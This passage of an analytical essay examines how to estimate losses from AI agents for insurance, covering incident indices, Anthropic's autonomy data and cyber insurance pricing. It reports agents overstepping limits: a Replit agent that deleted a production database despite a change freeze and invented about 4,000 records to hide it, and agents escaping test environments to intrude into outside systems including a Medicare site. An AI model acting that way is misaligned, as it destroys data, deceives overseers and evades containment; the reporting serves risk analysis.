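A large enough increase in under-reporting could explain the whole decline. If half of all incidents entered the records in 2023 but only a tenth did in 2025, for example, the true rate per unit of use would not have fallen at all. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown as AI failures have become less newsworthy, though they don't estimate by how much. Other biases inflate the incident index. For example, companies that invest more in detection find more violations, which makes the index grow faster than actual harm.

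Usage, the denominator of an incident rate, is also hard to measure. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, so an invoice that once took 1,000 tokens to process might now take 20,000. Usage measured in tokens would have grown 20-fold, but the company would still have only one invoice that the model could get wrong.

One comparison in the appendix avoids some of these problems by dividing a single company's incidents by its own usage. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%, while the full index fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection may hide some of the improvement at OpenAI, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the 80% figure as a measurement.

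Other counts of AI incidents also rose, but more slowly than the combined index. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports that the insurance broker WTW found AI incidents rose by roughly 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The AI Incident Database series grew at a similar rate, roughly doubling in the two years to 2025. Much of the index's faster growth must therefore come from its other series, which largely measure chatbot misuse and legal disputes.

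The organisation behind the index, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies and insures AI agents, as Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes. It therefore benefits if customers believe that agents are insurable, but Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incident index is very noisy and that three annual data points can't establish a statistically significant trend. Their conclusion that usage is growing faster than incidents seems reasonable, but the index can't supply a loss event frequency for any particular agent.

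### How much autonomy agents get in practice

Developers of AI models can see much more of total agent use, the denominator of an incident rate, than outsiders can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, the actions agents take through software, from customers who build on Anthropic's models. Claude, Anthropic's own model, scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm.

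About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified a call as involving a person when none was involved. But some customers may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

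These figures are reassuring about the typical action, but estimating losses requires knowing how often agents without safeguards take irreversible actions. If safeguards were equally common for reversible and irreversible actions, irreversible actions by agents without safeguards would make up about 0.16% of calls, or 1,600 in the sample. The actual share could be between zero and 0.8%, depending on how consistently companies safeguard irreversible actions.

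The share of irreversible actions also depends on how many steps a task has. Suppose the invoice agent makes 50 tool calls for each invoice and the last call pays it. Only 2% of the agent's calls are irreversible, even though every invoice involves an irreversible call. Anthropic can't reliably group its customers' calls into tasks, so it can't report the share of tasks that include an irreversible step. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent, so payments have little effect on the averages.

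The risk scores are Claude's judgements and aren't based on losses. A group of calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patient records averaged 4.4 for risk. Some of the trades may have been simulated, which would justify a low score. But Lobstar Wilde, the agent that accidentally gave away its tokens, was also a cryptocurrency trader. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements.

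### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic also studied its coding agent, Claude Code, where it can follow whole sessions. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

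Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. This is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work. Many interruptions have nothing to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

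Watching an agent and interrupting it works fairly well for code, because programmers can test the code before release. It would work much less well for the invoice agent, because a clerk who notices a wrong payment a minute after the agent sends it can fix the mistake only if the bank can reverse the payment.

Supervision was also less common on more complex work. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. A company that estimated supervision from its clerk's easy invoices could therefore overestimate how closely anyone checks the difficult ones.

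Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models and more skilled users are a more likely explanation for both changes than a benefit from autonomy itself. The data don't show what would have happened if the same staff had intervened less with the same model.

These measurements are already somewhat out of date because they end in early 2026, before Claude Code replaced permission requests with automatic checks by default. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people up to April 2026, and gives users' average time with Claude Code as 20 hours a week. Hours of use would be a helpful denominator for loss rates, as miles driven are for car insurers. But calculating losses per thousand hours would require recording the same users'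 losses. To test the effect of autonomy, someone would also have to record which sessions ran without approval.

### What the public records leave out

The data for the numerator are worse. In September 2026, RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson published counts of generative AI incidents and lawsuits, summarised in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026).

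| Record | Total | Largest group | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 713 | 599 (84%) concern misinformation or deepfakes | 114 |
| Generative AI lawsuits | 249 | 150 (60%) concern intellectual property or how developers trained models | 99 |

An invoice agent doesn't make deepfakes or train models, so most of these records are irrelevant to its risk. At most 114 of the incidents could resemble its failures, and some of those will be about chatbots. The AI Incident Database also covers more than its name might suggest. For example, entry 1697 is about a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

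Agents may cause more losses than these records show, because some losses never become public. A duplicate payment is visible only to the two companies involved, whereas a fake video of a politician is public from the start. Lawsuits also miss losses such as an agent deleting its own company's files, because nobody outside has been harmed and there may be no one to sue. Sellers (2026) writes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that deploy AI "barely register in the data yet".

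An analyst who used these records to set the inputs of a FAIR model would therefore give far too much weight to copyright and deepfakes. More detailed coding would help, although it would still miss incidents that nobody reported. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) classified 499 public incidents by what failed, what harm followed and who suffered it. A loss model needs the same separation, because one failure can lead to very different losses.

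### Do ordinary security controls help?

Erin Kenneally has used similar records to argue that conventional cybersecurity is aimed at the wrong threats. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that she coded 357 public AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. For 329 of them, or 92%, she found no standard cyber control that would have helped. Controls would have partly helped in the other 28, but would not have fully prevented any. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to give insurers the evidence to price AI risk, so it benefits if insurers believe existing methods don't work.

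Her general point is sound. Login checks establish who is acting and patches fix known flaws, but neither tests whether an authorised agent has made a good decision. The invoice agent could misread a total and pay ten times too much even if every security control worked as intended.

The 92% figure is much less informative because it depends on which incidents are in the sample. No company's security software can stop a stranger from posting a deepfake. If 84% of Kenneally's 357 incidents concerned misinformation or deepfakes, as in RAND's count, about 57 would remain, and the 28 incidents in which controls helped could be about half of those. Her sample may have a different mix, but this hypothetical split shows that the figure could be 92% for all AI incidents and much lower for agents.

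Lists of public incidents also underrepresent the successes of controls, because an attack that a control stops completely usually leaves no incident to report. A study of only fatal car crashes would underestimate seat belts for the same reason. A fairer test would compare losses at companies that have a control with losses at similar companies that don't.

The definition of a standard control also matters. Kenneally considered controls that companies put in place before a breach, such as login checks, patching and software that looks for malicious activity. Separate backups and limits on what an agent can change are also conventional controls, and they are directly relevant when an agent deletes data.

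### Agents that deleted production data

Coding agents have caused some of the clearest losses, including the outage at PocketOS. Trout and colleagues report that a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion.

It is difficult to calculate a rate from such cases because nobody publishes the number of sessions in which a coding agent could change a live database. Even with that number, the estimate would be imprecise. If these were the only two deletions in a known period, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would run from about 0.24 to 7.2, a 30-fold range. They are very unlikely to be the only two, partly because, as the Replit case suggests, an agent can delay discovery of a deletion by inventing records to hide it.

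The cases are more useful for understanding severity. Whether a deletion is reversible depends on the company's backups, so the same command might set one company back an hour and put another out of business. PocketOS had backups, but the agent was able to delete them too. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible relies on what Claude could infer from each tool call and its context, which often won't show whether a working backup exists.

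The cause of an incident is harder to classify than the damage. Trout and colleagues list the Replit case as an alignment failure, a category that covers both misunderstood instructions and adversarial behavior. An insurer would want to separate the two, because clearer instructions might prevent a misunderstanding but wouldn't stop an agent that interpreted the freeze correctly and violated it anyway.

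### Intrusions during tests

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed more unusual incidents, in which their agents attacked companies without direct human instruction. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reported in August that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had done this after escaping controlled test environments. Those incidents caused no reported damage. Google confirmed similar intrusions in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

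Later in September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that the agent was on a test run involving research into public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no indication it had reached patients' personal details.

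These events can't provide a failure rate for the invoice agent. Several happened in cybersecurity tests, where the model's task was to break into something, and the developers haven't published the number of comparable test runs. Four intrusions in 1,000 runs would be a much higher rate than four in ten million.

The number of incidents depends on what is being measured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four intrusions by Claude models that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The models entered four outside systems, but the right count for estimating how often such failures arise may be closer to one, because the intrusions shared a cause.

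### Counting serious events with no reported damage

Recording these intrusions as zero loss would understate even the financial loss in the Medicare case, because the response cost money. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government commissioned a review that involved the prime minister's department and five other public bodies. Under FAIR, the staff time spent on it would count as part of the loss.

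If an event really costs nothing, however, including it changes both parts of the expected loss: the frequency of events and their average cost. Suppose a company's agents cause 20 serious events in a year, of which one costs $1 million and 19 cost nothing.

| What the record includes | Frequency | Average loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 events | 20 | $50,000 | $1 million |
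| Only the event with a loss | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Frequency from all events, severity from losses only | 20 | $1 million | $20 million |
| Frequency from losses only, severity from all events | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

Either definition works if the analyst uses it consistently, but mixing them can make the answer 20 times too high or too low. This mistake is easy to make with agents because incident databases include many harmless events, while the insurance claims that Verizon analysed don't include any that paid nothing.

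The safest approach is to record near misses separately, with the actual cost in one column and a range for the plausible cost in another. The plausible cost is a judgement, so analysts should keep it apart from money that companies actually lost. If experts think each of the 19 harmless events had a 5% chance of costing $1 million, the near misses add $950,000 of expected loss, but at 1% they add only $190,000.

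Near misses are valuable mainly because they are more common than losses. If a change in an agent's permissions doubled its failure rate, a company would struggle to notice losses rising from one a year to two, but it could notice serious near misses rising from 20 to 40 before any failure became expensive.

This works only if the share of failures that cause a loss stays roughly constant, and removing human approval changes that share. Suppose the invoice agent drafts 100 wrong payments a year and the clerk stops 90. The company records 90 near misses and 10 losses. Without the clerk, it records 100 losses and no near misses, so anyone who tracked only near misses would wrongly conclude that the agent had become safe.

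### Late and missing reports

Some records are also incomplete because reports arrive late. OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare incident, which Australia's prime minister called "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). There were also delays within the government, according to emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

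Reporting delays make recent periods look safer than they were. If ten incidents happen every quarter and half of them come to light only in the following quarter, the latest quarter will always show five, even though the risk hasn't changed. Insurers routinely correct for this by estimating claims that have occurred but haven't been reported yet. They base the correction on past delays, and few have been recorded for agents.

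Governments may eventually require faster reports. One of the published recommendations from PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behavior and cyber incidents involving agents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but this one commits it only to considering a requirement.

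In the United States, CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a two-track incident database at NIST, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Trout and colleagues similarly recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for other incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and discusses design choices including mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and near-miss reports.

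Mandatory reports are better than voluntary ones for estimating how often incidents happen, provided that companies comply and the reporting threshold stays the same. The number of voluntary reports depends on how willing people are to make them, so a rise could mean that agents have become more dangerous or just that users have started to trust the reporting system. Voluntary reports are better for learning how failures happen.

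Even complete data on AI harms would go out of date quickly. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) argues that past data will often be a weak basis for modelling the most important future risks, partly because the technology changes so fast. A company that replaces its model every few months may never have the ten years of comparable records that it could collect on fraud against its staff. It would have to pool data from many companies that use the same model in similar ways.

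Calculating failure rates from these reports would also require a matching count of agents' actions. Aviation authorities can divide accidents by flights, but an incident database contains only failures. Model developers could supply part of the count, since they already see their customers' tool calls. For instance, a developer could publish how many payments agents made each quarter with and without human approval. If companies reported wrong payments in the same two categories, an insurer could at least compare the error rates.

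## Cyber insurance prices and what they failed to anticipate

Insurers have to set prices before incident records are complete, because companies want quotes now. An insurer that charges too little loses its own money, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate than most people who estimate cyber risk. If premiums were good estimates of expected loss, the finance director could ask for quotes with and without the clerk approving payments, and the difference would estimate how much the clerk's approval reduces expected loss.

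### What a premium pays for

*The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance* (Romanosky, 2022) gives an example of a very simple premium. The insurer expects 0.2% of its customers to claim for a computer attack each year, at an average cost of $49,800, so it expects to pay $99.60 per policy. It adds a load equal to 35% of the price, which makes the price $99.60 ÷ 0.65 = $153.

Insurers also have to charge for the chance that many customers claim at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $20 million in a year. But if the losses all come from a single event that hits every customer at once, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The risk of many claims from one cause is called accumulation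 risk, and an insurer that faces it needs much more capital for the same expected claims.

The modelling company CyberCube estimated that $20 billion of capital stood behind about $8 billion of US standalone cyber premiums in 2023, enough to cover a year of losses so bad that it is expected once in 250 years. Investors want a return on that capital, and customers pay for it through their premiums. If investors wanted an extra 10% a year for taking this risk, that would cost $2 billion, or a quarter of the premiums. The $20 billion figure depends on a model, because nobody has 250 years of data on cyber losses.

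Competition can change the price of insurance without any change in risk. Suppose an insurer charges $10,000 for a policy with expected claims of $5,000. A rival offers the same cover for $8,500, and the insurer matches it. The expected loss ratio, which is claims costs divided by premiums, rises from 50% to 59%, though the customer's risk is the same. If expected claims had risen to $6,000 in the same year, the price would have fallen by 15% while the risk rose by 20%.

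### How insurers set their rates

Many US insurers have to file their pricing formulas with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The filings contained 69 distinct rate schedules. Nineteen used a flat rate, in a few cases adjusted for broad hazard groups. The other 50 started from a base rate that depended on the customer, and 39 of those also adjusted the price based on answers to security questions.

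In 56 filings, the insurer explained where its numbers came from. Some insurers used surveys and industry reports. Others relied on their underwriters' judgement, or set rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors". One insurer had received no cyber claims in three years. Another borrowed its loss trend from fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage things like pension plans, because the two types of policy had similar limits.

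In a presentation of the study, Romanosky and colleagues show how much some typical factors could change a price:

| Factor | Lowest | Highest | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, by the customer's assets | $5,000 | $45,000 | 9 |
| Industry | × 0.85 | × 1.20 | 1.4 |
| Having an up-to-date security policy | × 0.80 | × 1.20 | 1.5 |

Size clearly mattered most among these. However, insurers multiply several security factors together, and five factors with the same range as the one in the table could change a price 7.6-fold, so security could in principle matter almost as much as size. In practice, the underwriter had a lot of discretion, since a company with the best answers on its security policy could get any factor from 0.80 to 0.90.

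The questions were often superficial. Insurers typically asked whether a customer had a security policy, not what was in it. Few asked how many devices or internet addresses the customer had, so most knew less about its attack surface than Liu and colleagues learned by scanning networks from outside. Adriko and Nurse also found, in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, that application forms under-represent recommended security controls.

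These filings also cover a shrinking share of the market. Insurers that sell "surplus lines" policies can avoid some state rules, including those on filing rates. Policies sold under the full rules brought in 73% of US-based insurers' cyber premiums in 2019 but only 39% in 2024, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators.

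### Working backwards from prices to losses

If a premium reflects expected claims, researchers should be able to infer an insurer's expectations from its prices. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, tried this with 6,828 prices from 26 filings in California. They calculated what each insurer would charge an imaginary retailer with $50 million in revenue for cyber liability cover, which pays when others make claims against the company.

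The method relies on how the price changes with the amount of cover. One insurer's formula gives $4,964 for a policy that pays up to $1 million and $5,619 for one that pays up to $2 million, so the second million of cover adds $655. If prices equal expected claims, the insurer expects to pay out $655 a year on that second million, the same as if the retailer had a 0.066% chance in a year of a loss large enough to use all of it. The discounts for larger deductibles give the same kind of information about small losses.

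| Part of the loss | Price of covering it | Implied chance per year of a loss this large |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $25,000 | $261 | 1.7% |
| $25,000 to $50,000 | $314 | 1.3% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | $366 | 0.7% |
| Second million of cover | $655 | 0.066% |
| Third million of cover | $561 | 0.056% |

The implied chance of a loss barely falls between the second million dollars of coverage and the third. This could be because the insurer thinks that a loss above $2 million will usually exceed $3 million as well, or because it charges more for capital at higher limits, and we can't tell which from the prices.

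Woods and colleagues used a program to infer a loss distribution from each insurer's filed prices. The program chose a distribution, calculated the price it implied for every combination of limit and deductible, and adjusted the distribution until the calculated prices were as close as possible to the filed ones. They assumed that insurers spend the whole premium on claims, which they acknowledge overstates losses. No single type of distribution worked for every insurer. The most successful type gave the closest fit for 16 of the 26 sets of prices, but its prices were still off by 22% on average across all 26.

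Insurers' prices for the same imaginary retailer varied widely. The base premium for liability cover ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, a factor of almost 18. Cover for wire transfer fraud, which is closest to the invoice example, ranged from $157 to $2,108 among the ten insurers that offered it. Differences in policy wording probably explain part of this 13-fold difference, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

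Woods and colleagues averaged the 26 distributions in the hope that individual errors would cancel out. The average implied an expected liability loss of $428,000 a year, about 60 times the average base premium of $7,211. If premiums cover expected claims, this estimate can be right only if nearly all of the expected loss is above the policy limits.

A policy that pays at most $5 million costs the same whether the worst possible loss is $10 million or $10 billion, so its price contains no information about losses above the limit, and the fitted curve has to extrapolate. For one insurer, the curve gave a small probability to losses of $1 billion to $10 billion, which contributed 54% of the $428,000. A shop with $50 million in revenue would go bankrupt long before paying out $1 billion. Woods and colleagues point out the problem and suggest that readers may prefer to leave that insurer out.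 Their estimate of a 2.3% annual chance of a loss between $100,000 and $10 million is more useful, because it mostly concerns losses that insurers had priced.

Averaging also helps less when insurers copy each other's estimates. The 2019 study found that some insurers based their rates on competitors' rates, and NAIC reports that five reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) take about 62% of cyber reinsurance premiums. An error could easily spread to most of the market. Competition should correct prices that are too high, because a rival can charge less and still make money, but it does less to correct prices that are too low. An insurer that notices that a price is too low can refuse to match it, but customers will buy from its competitors until the claims arrive.

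### NotPetya

Three large events show how much insurance prices anticipated. One was the NotPetya malware, which spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world in June 2017 and destroyed their data. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, mostly under property policies. Several governments had blamed Russia, and Merck's insurers refused to pay on the grounds that the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023, and the remaining parties settled in early 2024.

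Property Claim Services estimated the total insured loss at more than $3 billion, with about 90% falling on policies that were not sold as cyber insurance. Many of these policies neither clearly included nor clearly excluded cyber attacks, which insurers call silent cover. Cyber premiums in 2017 did not reflect most of the insured loss, because insurers had collected the relevant premiums for risks such as fire and flood.

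The formulas used to price cyber policies are therefore hard to blame. But the attack also had little visible effect on some of them afterwards. Woods and colleagues found only three insurers that had updated their filed prices for the same policy, and one of them cut its prices sharply in 2018.

### The ransomware surge

The rise in ransomware from 2019 to 2021 is a fairer test, because cyber policies were meant to cover it. Woods and colleagues studied filings up to the end of 2018, in which 14 insurers offered ransomware cover as an addition to a liability policy. The addition cost $843 on average, about 12% of the average price of the liability cover. Other parts of a policy would cover some losses from a ransomware attack, such as lost income, but these prices give little evidence that insurers expected ransomware to become their main problem.

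AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, put the US cyber loss ratio at 44.8% in 2019 and 67.8% in 2020. Premiums changed after this increase. The table uses NAIC's figures for US-based insurers, and its last column divides premiums by the number of policies.

| Year | Premiums | Policies | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.25 billion | 3.31 million | $680 |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 |
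| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,659 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 |

Cyber insurance premiums rose about a year after claims did. In 2020, claims costs per policy rose by about half, from roughly $305 to $464, while the average premium barely moved. The average premium then nearly doubled in 2021 and rose by another 44% in 2022, though some of this increase reflects a shift towards larger policies rather than higher prices for the same cover.

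An insurer could reasonably respond that annual policies are designed to let it raise prices after a year of losses, so it needs only to survive ransomware, not forecast it. That works for the insurer, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to use the price as a warning, because by 2021 the company would have learned of the threat sooner from the news.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. A model that starts from attackers would have missed this event because there was no attack. It could also have counted CrowdStrike's software as lowering the risk of such an event when the software raised it, because insurers generally consider customers safer if they use this kind of software. The software probably does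 make each customer safer, but it also gave thousands of them a common point of failure.

Early estimates of the insured loss varied by a factor of five. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion, and CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it.

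Global cyber premiums were nearly $15 billion in 2024, so the insured loss was between 2% and 10% of a year's premiums, which insurers could afford. US rates fell by 5% on average in the last quarter of the year, rather than rising as they had in 2021.

This could mean that earlier premiums had included enough for such an event, or that insurers were lucky that many companies had their most important systems running again within a day or so. Cover for lost income often starts only after a waiting period of eight hours or more. If the update had destroyed data, as NotPetya did, repairs would have taken much longer. One outage that insurers could afford doesn't settle whether $20 billion of capital is enough for the worst year in 250. The BIS, an organisation owned by central banks, now treats widespread outages without an attacker as a potential source of systemic risk.

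### Why some insurers paid out ten times as much as others

In 2024, loss ratios among the 20 largest groups in NAIC's data ranged from 9% at Beazley to 96% at Starr. If insurers were good at pricing, these ratios should be fairly similar, because riskier customers would pay more.

| Insurer | Cyber premiums, 2024 | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beazley | $185 million | 9% |
| Hartford | $186 million | 12% |
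| Chubb | $561 million | 36% |
| Travelers | $535 million | 54% |
| QBE | $184 million | 89% |
| Starr | $255 million | 96% |

Cyber losses have a heavy tail, so a few large claims can change an insurer's results for a whole year. If an insurer earns $200 million in premiums and normally pays $100 million in claims, five extra claims of $10 million each raise its loss ratio from 50% to 75%. The gap between Beazley and Starr therefore doesn't show that Beazley is ten times better at choosing customers. The figures also leave out business written through offshore companies. Beazley had so much of this business that moving a block of it to the US later made the group the second-largest US cyber insurer.

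Separating skill from luck would take several years of results. An insurer that stayed near 10% for five years while charging competitive prices would almost certainly know something others didn't, or have very different customers.

### Security controls and claims

Insurers are in a good position to learn which security controls work, because they know both what a customer said about its security and whether it later filed a claim. For a long time they made little use of this information. In 2022 Romanosky told a US government advisory council that insurers didn't know which controls reduced risk most, and proposed merging application forms with claims records to find out.

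In a 2023 analysis of this type by the broker Marsh McLennan, companies that hardened their systems, which usually includes switching off services they don't need, were about 5.6 times less likely to have a cyber incident than companies that didn't. Companies that required multifactor authentication, such as a code from a phone as well as a password, were only about 1.4 times less likely.

The first result is encouraging for attack-surface metrics, since hardening largely means reducing the attack surface. But neither number isolates the effect of a control. A company that hardens its systems carefully probably does many other things well. Multifactor authentication may look weak partly because insurers started to require it, so nearly every customer reports having it, including those that use it on only some accounts.

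Insurers can also use claims to identify specific weak products. *The Cyber Insurance Market Needs Rate*, by the insurer At-Bay, reports that between the second and third quarters of 2025, one ransomware group caused a 300% increase in incidents involving SonicWall devices, which employees use to connect to a company's network. Ransom demands in these attacks averaged $958,000. An insurer that sees such an increase early can warn customers who own the device, which helps them more than a higher premium a year later. At-Bay has a commercial interest in this finding because it also sells security services, and the increase in incidents doesn't measure the risk per device. But the example shows how quickly a risk factor can change, since a formula based on 2024 claims would have given these devices too little weight.

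### Choosing safer customers or making customers safer

Insurers often say that their requirements have made customers more secure. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) discusses insurance as a way to improve security. Falling claims alone don't show that the requirements worked, because an insurer can also reduce claims by dropping its worst customers.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Nine hundred have good security and a 1% chance of a claim each year, and 100 have poor security and a 10% chance. The insurer expects 19 claims a year, or 1.9 per 100 customers.

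| What the insurer does | Customers | Claims at this insurer | Claims per 100 customers | Incidents among all 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Drops the 100 with poor security | 900 | 9 | 1.0 | 19 |
| Gets those 100 to improve their security | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |

The insurer's claims rate falls to 1.0 in both cases, but only the improvements prevent incidents. If the insurer drops the customers, the ten other incidents still happen, either to companies insured elsewhere or to companies with no insurance.

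Insurers have probably become more selective, and their customers have probably become more secure. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* (2026) calls changes in which customers insurers accept, and on what terms, a key reason for their continued profits. It also credits faster detection of attacks, insurers' security requirements and customers' own spending, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. After the ransomware surge, the number of US policies fell by 6.8% in one year while premiums rose by 75%, which suggests that some customers either lost their cover or could no longer afford it.

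To separate the two, an insurer could follow the companies it turned down, or offer free security help to a random half of its weaker customers and compare their claims with the other half's. The second approach would also give evidence of the effect of a single change, which attack-surface studies lack.

### Falling prices and rising loss ratios in 2026

By late 2026 the pattern of 2021 had reversed. Hinton (2026) reports in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* that the US loss ratio rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, while prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. In Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), AM Best warns that insurers will struggle to lower the loss ratio while prices keep falling.

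A higher loss ratio doesn't necessarily mean more risk, because the ratio also rises when prices fall. With unchanged claims, an 8% price cut would have raised it from 48.7% to 53%. The number of claims rose by 20%, but the number of policies rose by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. That fall doesn't necessarily mean companies became safer, because a large number of new endorsements, which add a little cyber cover to another policy, would lower almost any average per policy. Hemenway (2026), in *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*, reports that endorsements are now the largest group. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) gives their average premium as $151, compared with $2,287 for a primary cyber policy.

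Even the average premium is uncertain. Dividing the NAIC's 2025 premiums by its 5.84 million policies gives $1,277, a fall of 21% in a year. AM Best counted roughly 4.7 million policies, which gives about $1,600, a fall of less than 2%. Sources also disagree about recent price changes. AM Best found that US price cuts were steepest in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while the broker Marsh told Dyson (2026) that US prices were close to flat in that first quarter. The two may cover different customers, whose prices can change by different amounts. In the UK, for example, Marsh reported an average fall of 7%, but a fall of 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion.

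Claims have also changed differently for large and smaller businesses. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that among the large companies insured by Chubb, claims fell from about 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to 10 in 2025, while the average claim nearly doubled. A full doubling would have raised the expected cost per policy by a third, even with fewer claims. For small and medium-sized businesses, the average claim fell from about $215,000 to $142,000.

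The 53% loss ratio may also be too low. Claims by outsiders, such as customers whose data a company lost, rose by 30% in 2025 and can take years to settle. Until these claims are settled, the ratio includes insurers' estimates of what they will pay.

Insurers mostly say that prices are still adequate, and they have a reasonable case. The broker Howden estimated that claims and expenses together averaged about 70% of cyber premiums, leaving a wide margin. If prices rose too far after the ransomware surge, some of the later cuts would have brought premiums closer to expected losses. S&P Global Ratings thinks a gradual recovery in prices is more likely than a sharp correction, but it doesn't rule out several years of losses. The margin in ordinary years is also meant to cover losses in rare, very bad years, so a few good years can't show that it was too large.

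Prices also respond only to losses that insurers pay. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for more than a month, yet it didn't push prices up, partly because some victims of that year's major attacks had little or no insurance. The BIS cites an estimate that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents.

Changes in the market price are therefore a poor guide to changes in risk. A company whose premium fell by 7% in the year it let its agent pay invoices without approval would learn almost nothing about the agent's risk from the discount. Comparing two quotes from the same insurer on the same day, one with payment approval and one without, is more promising, because competition and the cost of capital should affect both similarly. The difference would still be only as reliable as the insurer's basis for it, which might be a factor of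 1.2 for unapproved payments that the insurer chose by judgement or copied from a competitor.

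## How insurers are pricing, limiting or excluding AI agents

Comparing two quotes works only if the policy would cover losses the agent causes. If a policy excludes everything an AI system does, removing the clerk costs the insurer nothing, so the two quotes should be the same. They would also be the same if the insurer never asked whether the company uses agents. In both cases, the clerk could still affect the risk even though the quotes are equal.

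### Exclusions, named cover and silence

For *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND report that gives counts of AI incidents and lawsuits, Romanosky and Robinson also read insurers' filings with US state regulators. Hinton reports that they sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them and those whose policies don't mention them. The same insurer can treat AI losses differently in different types of policy.

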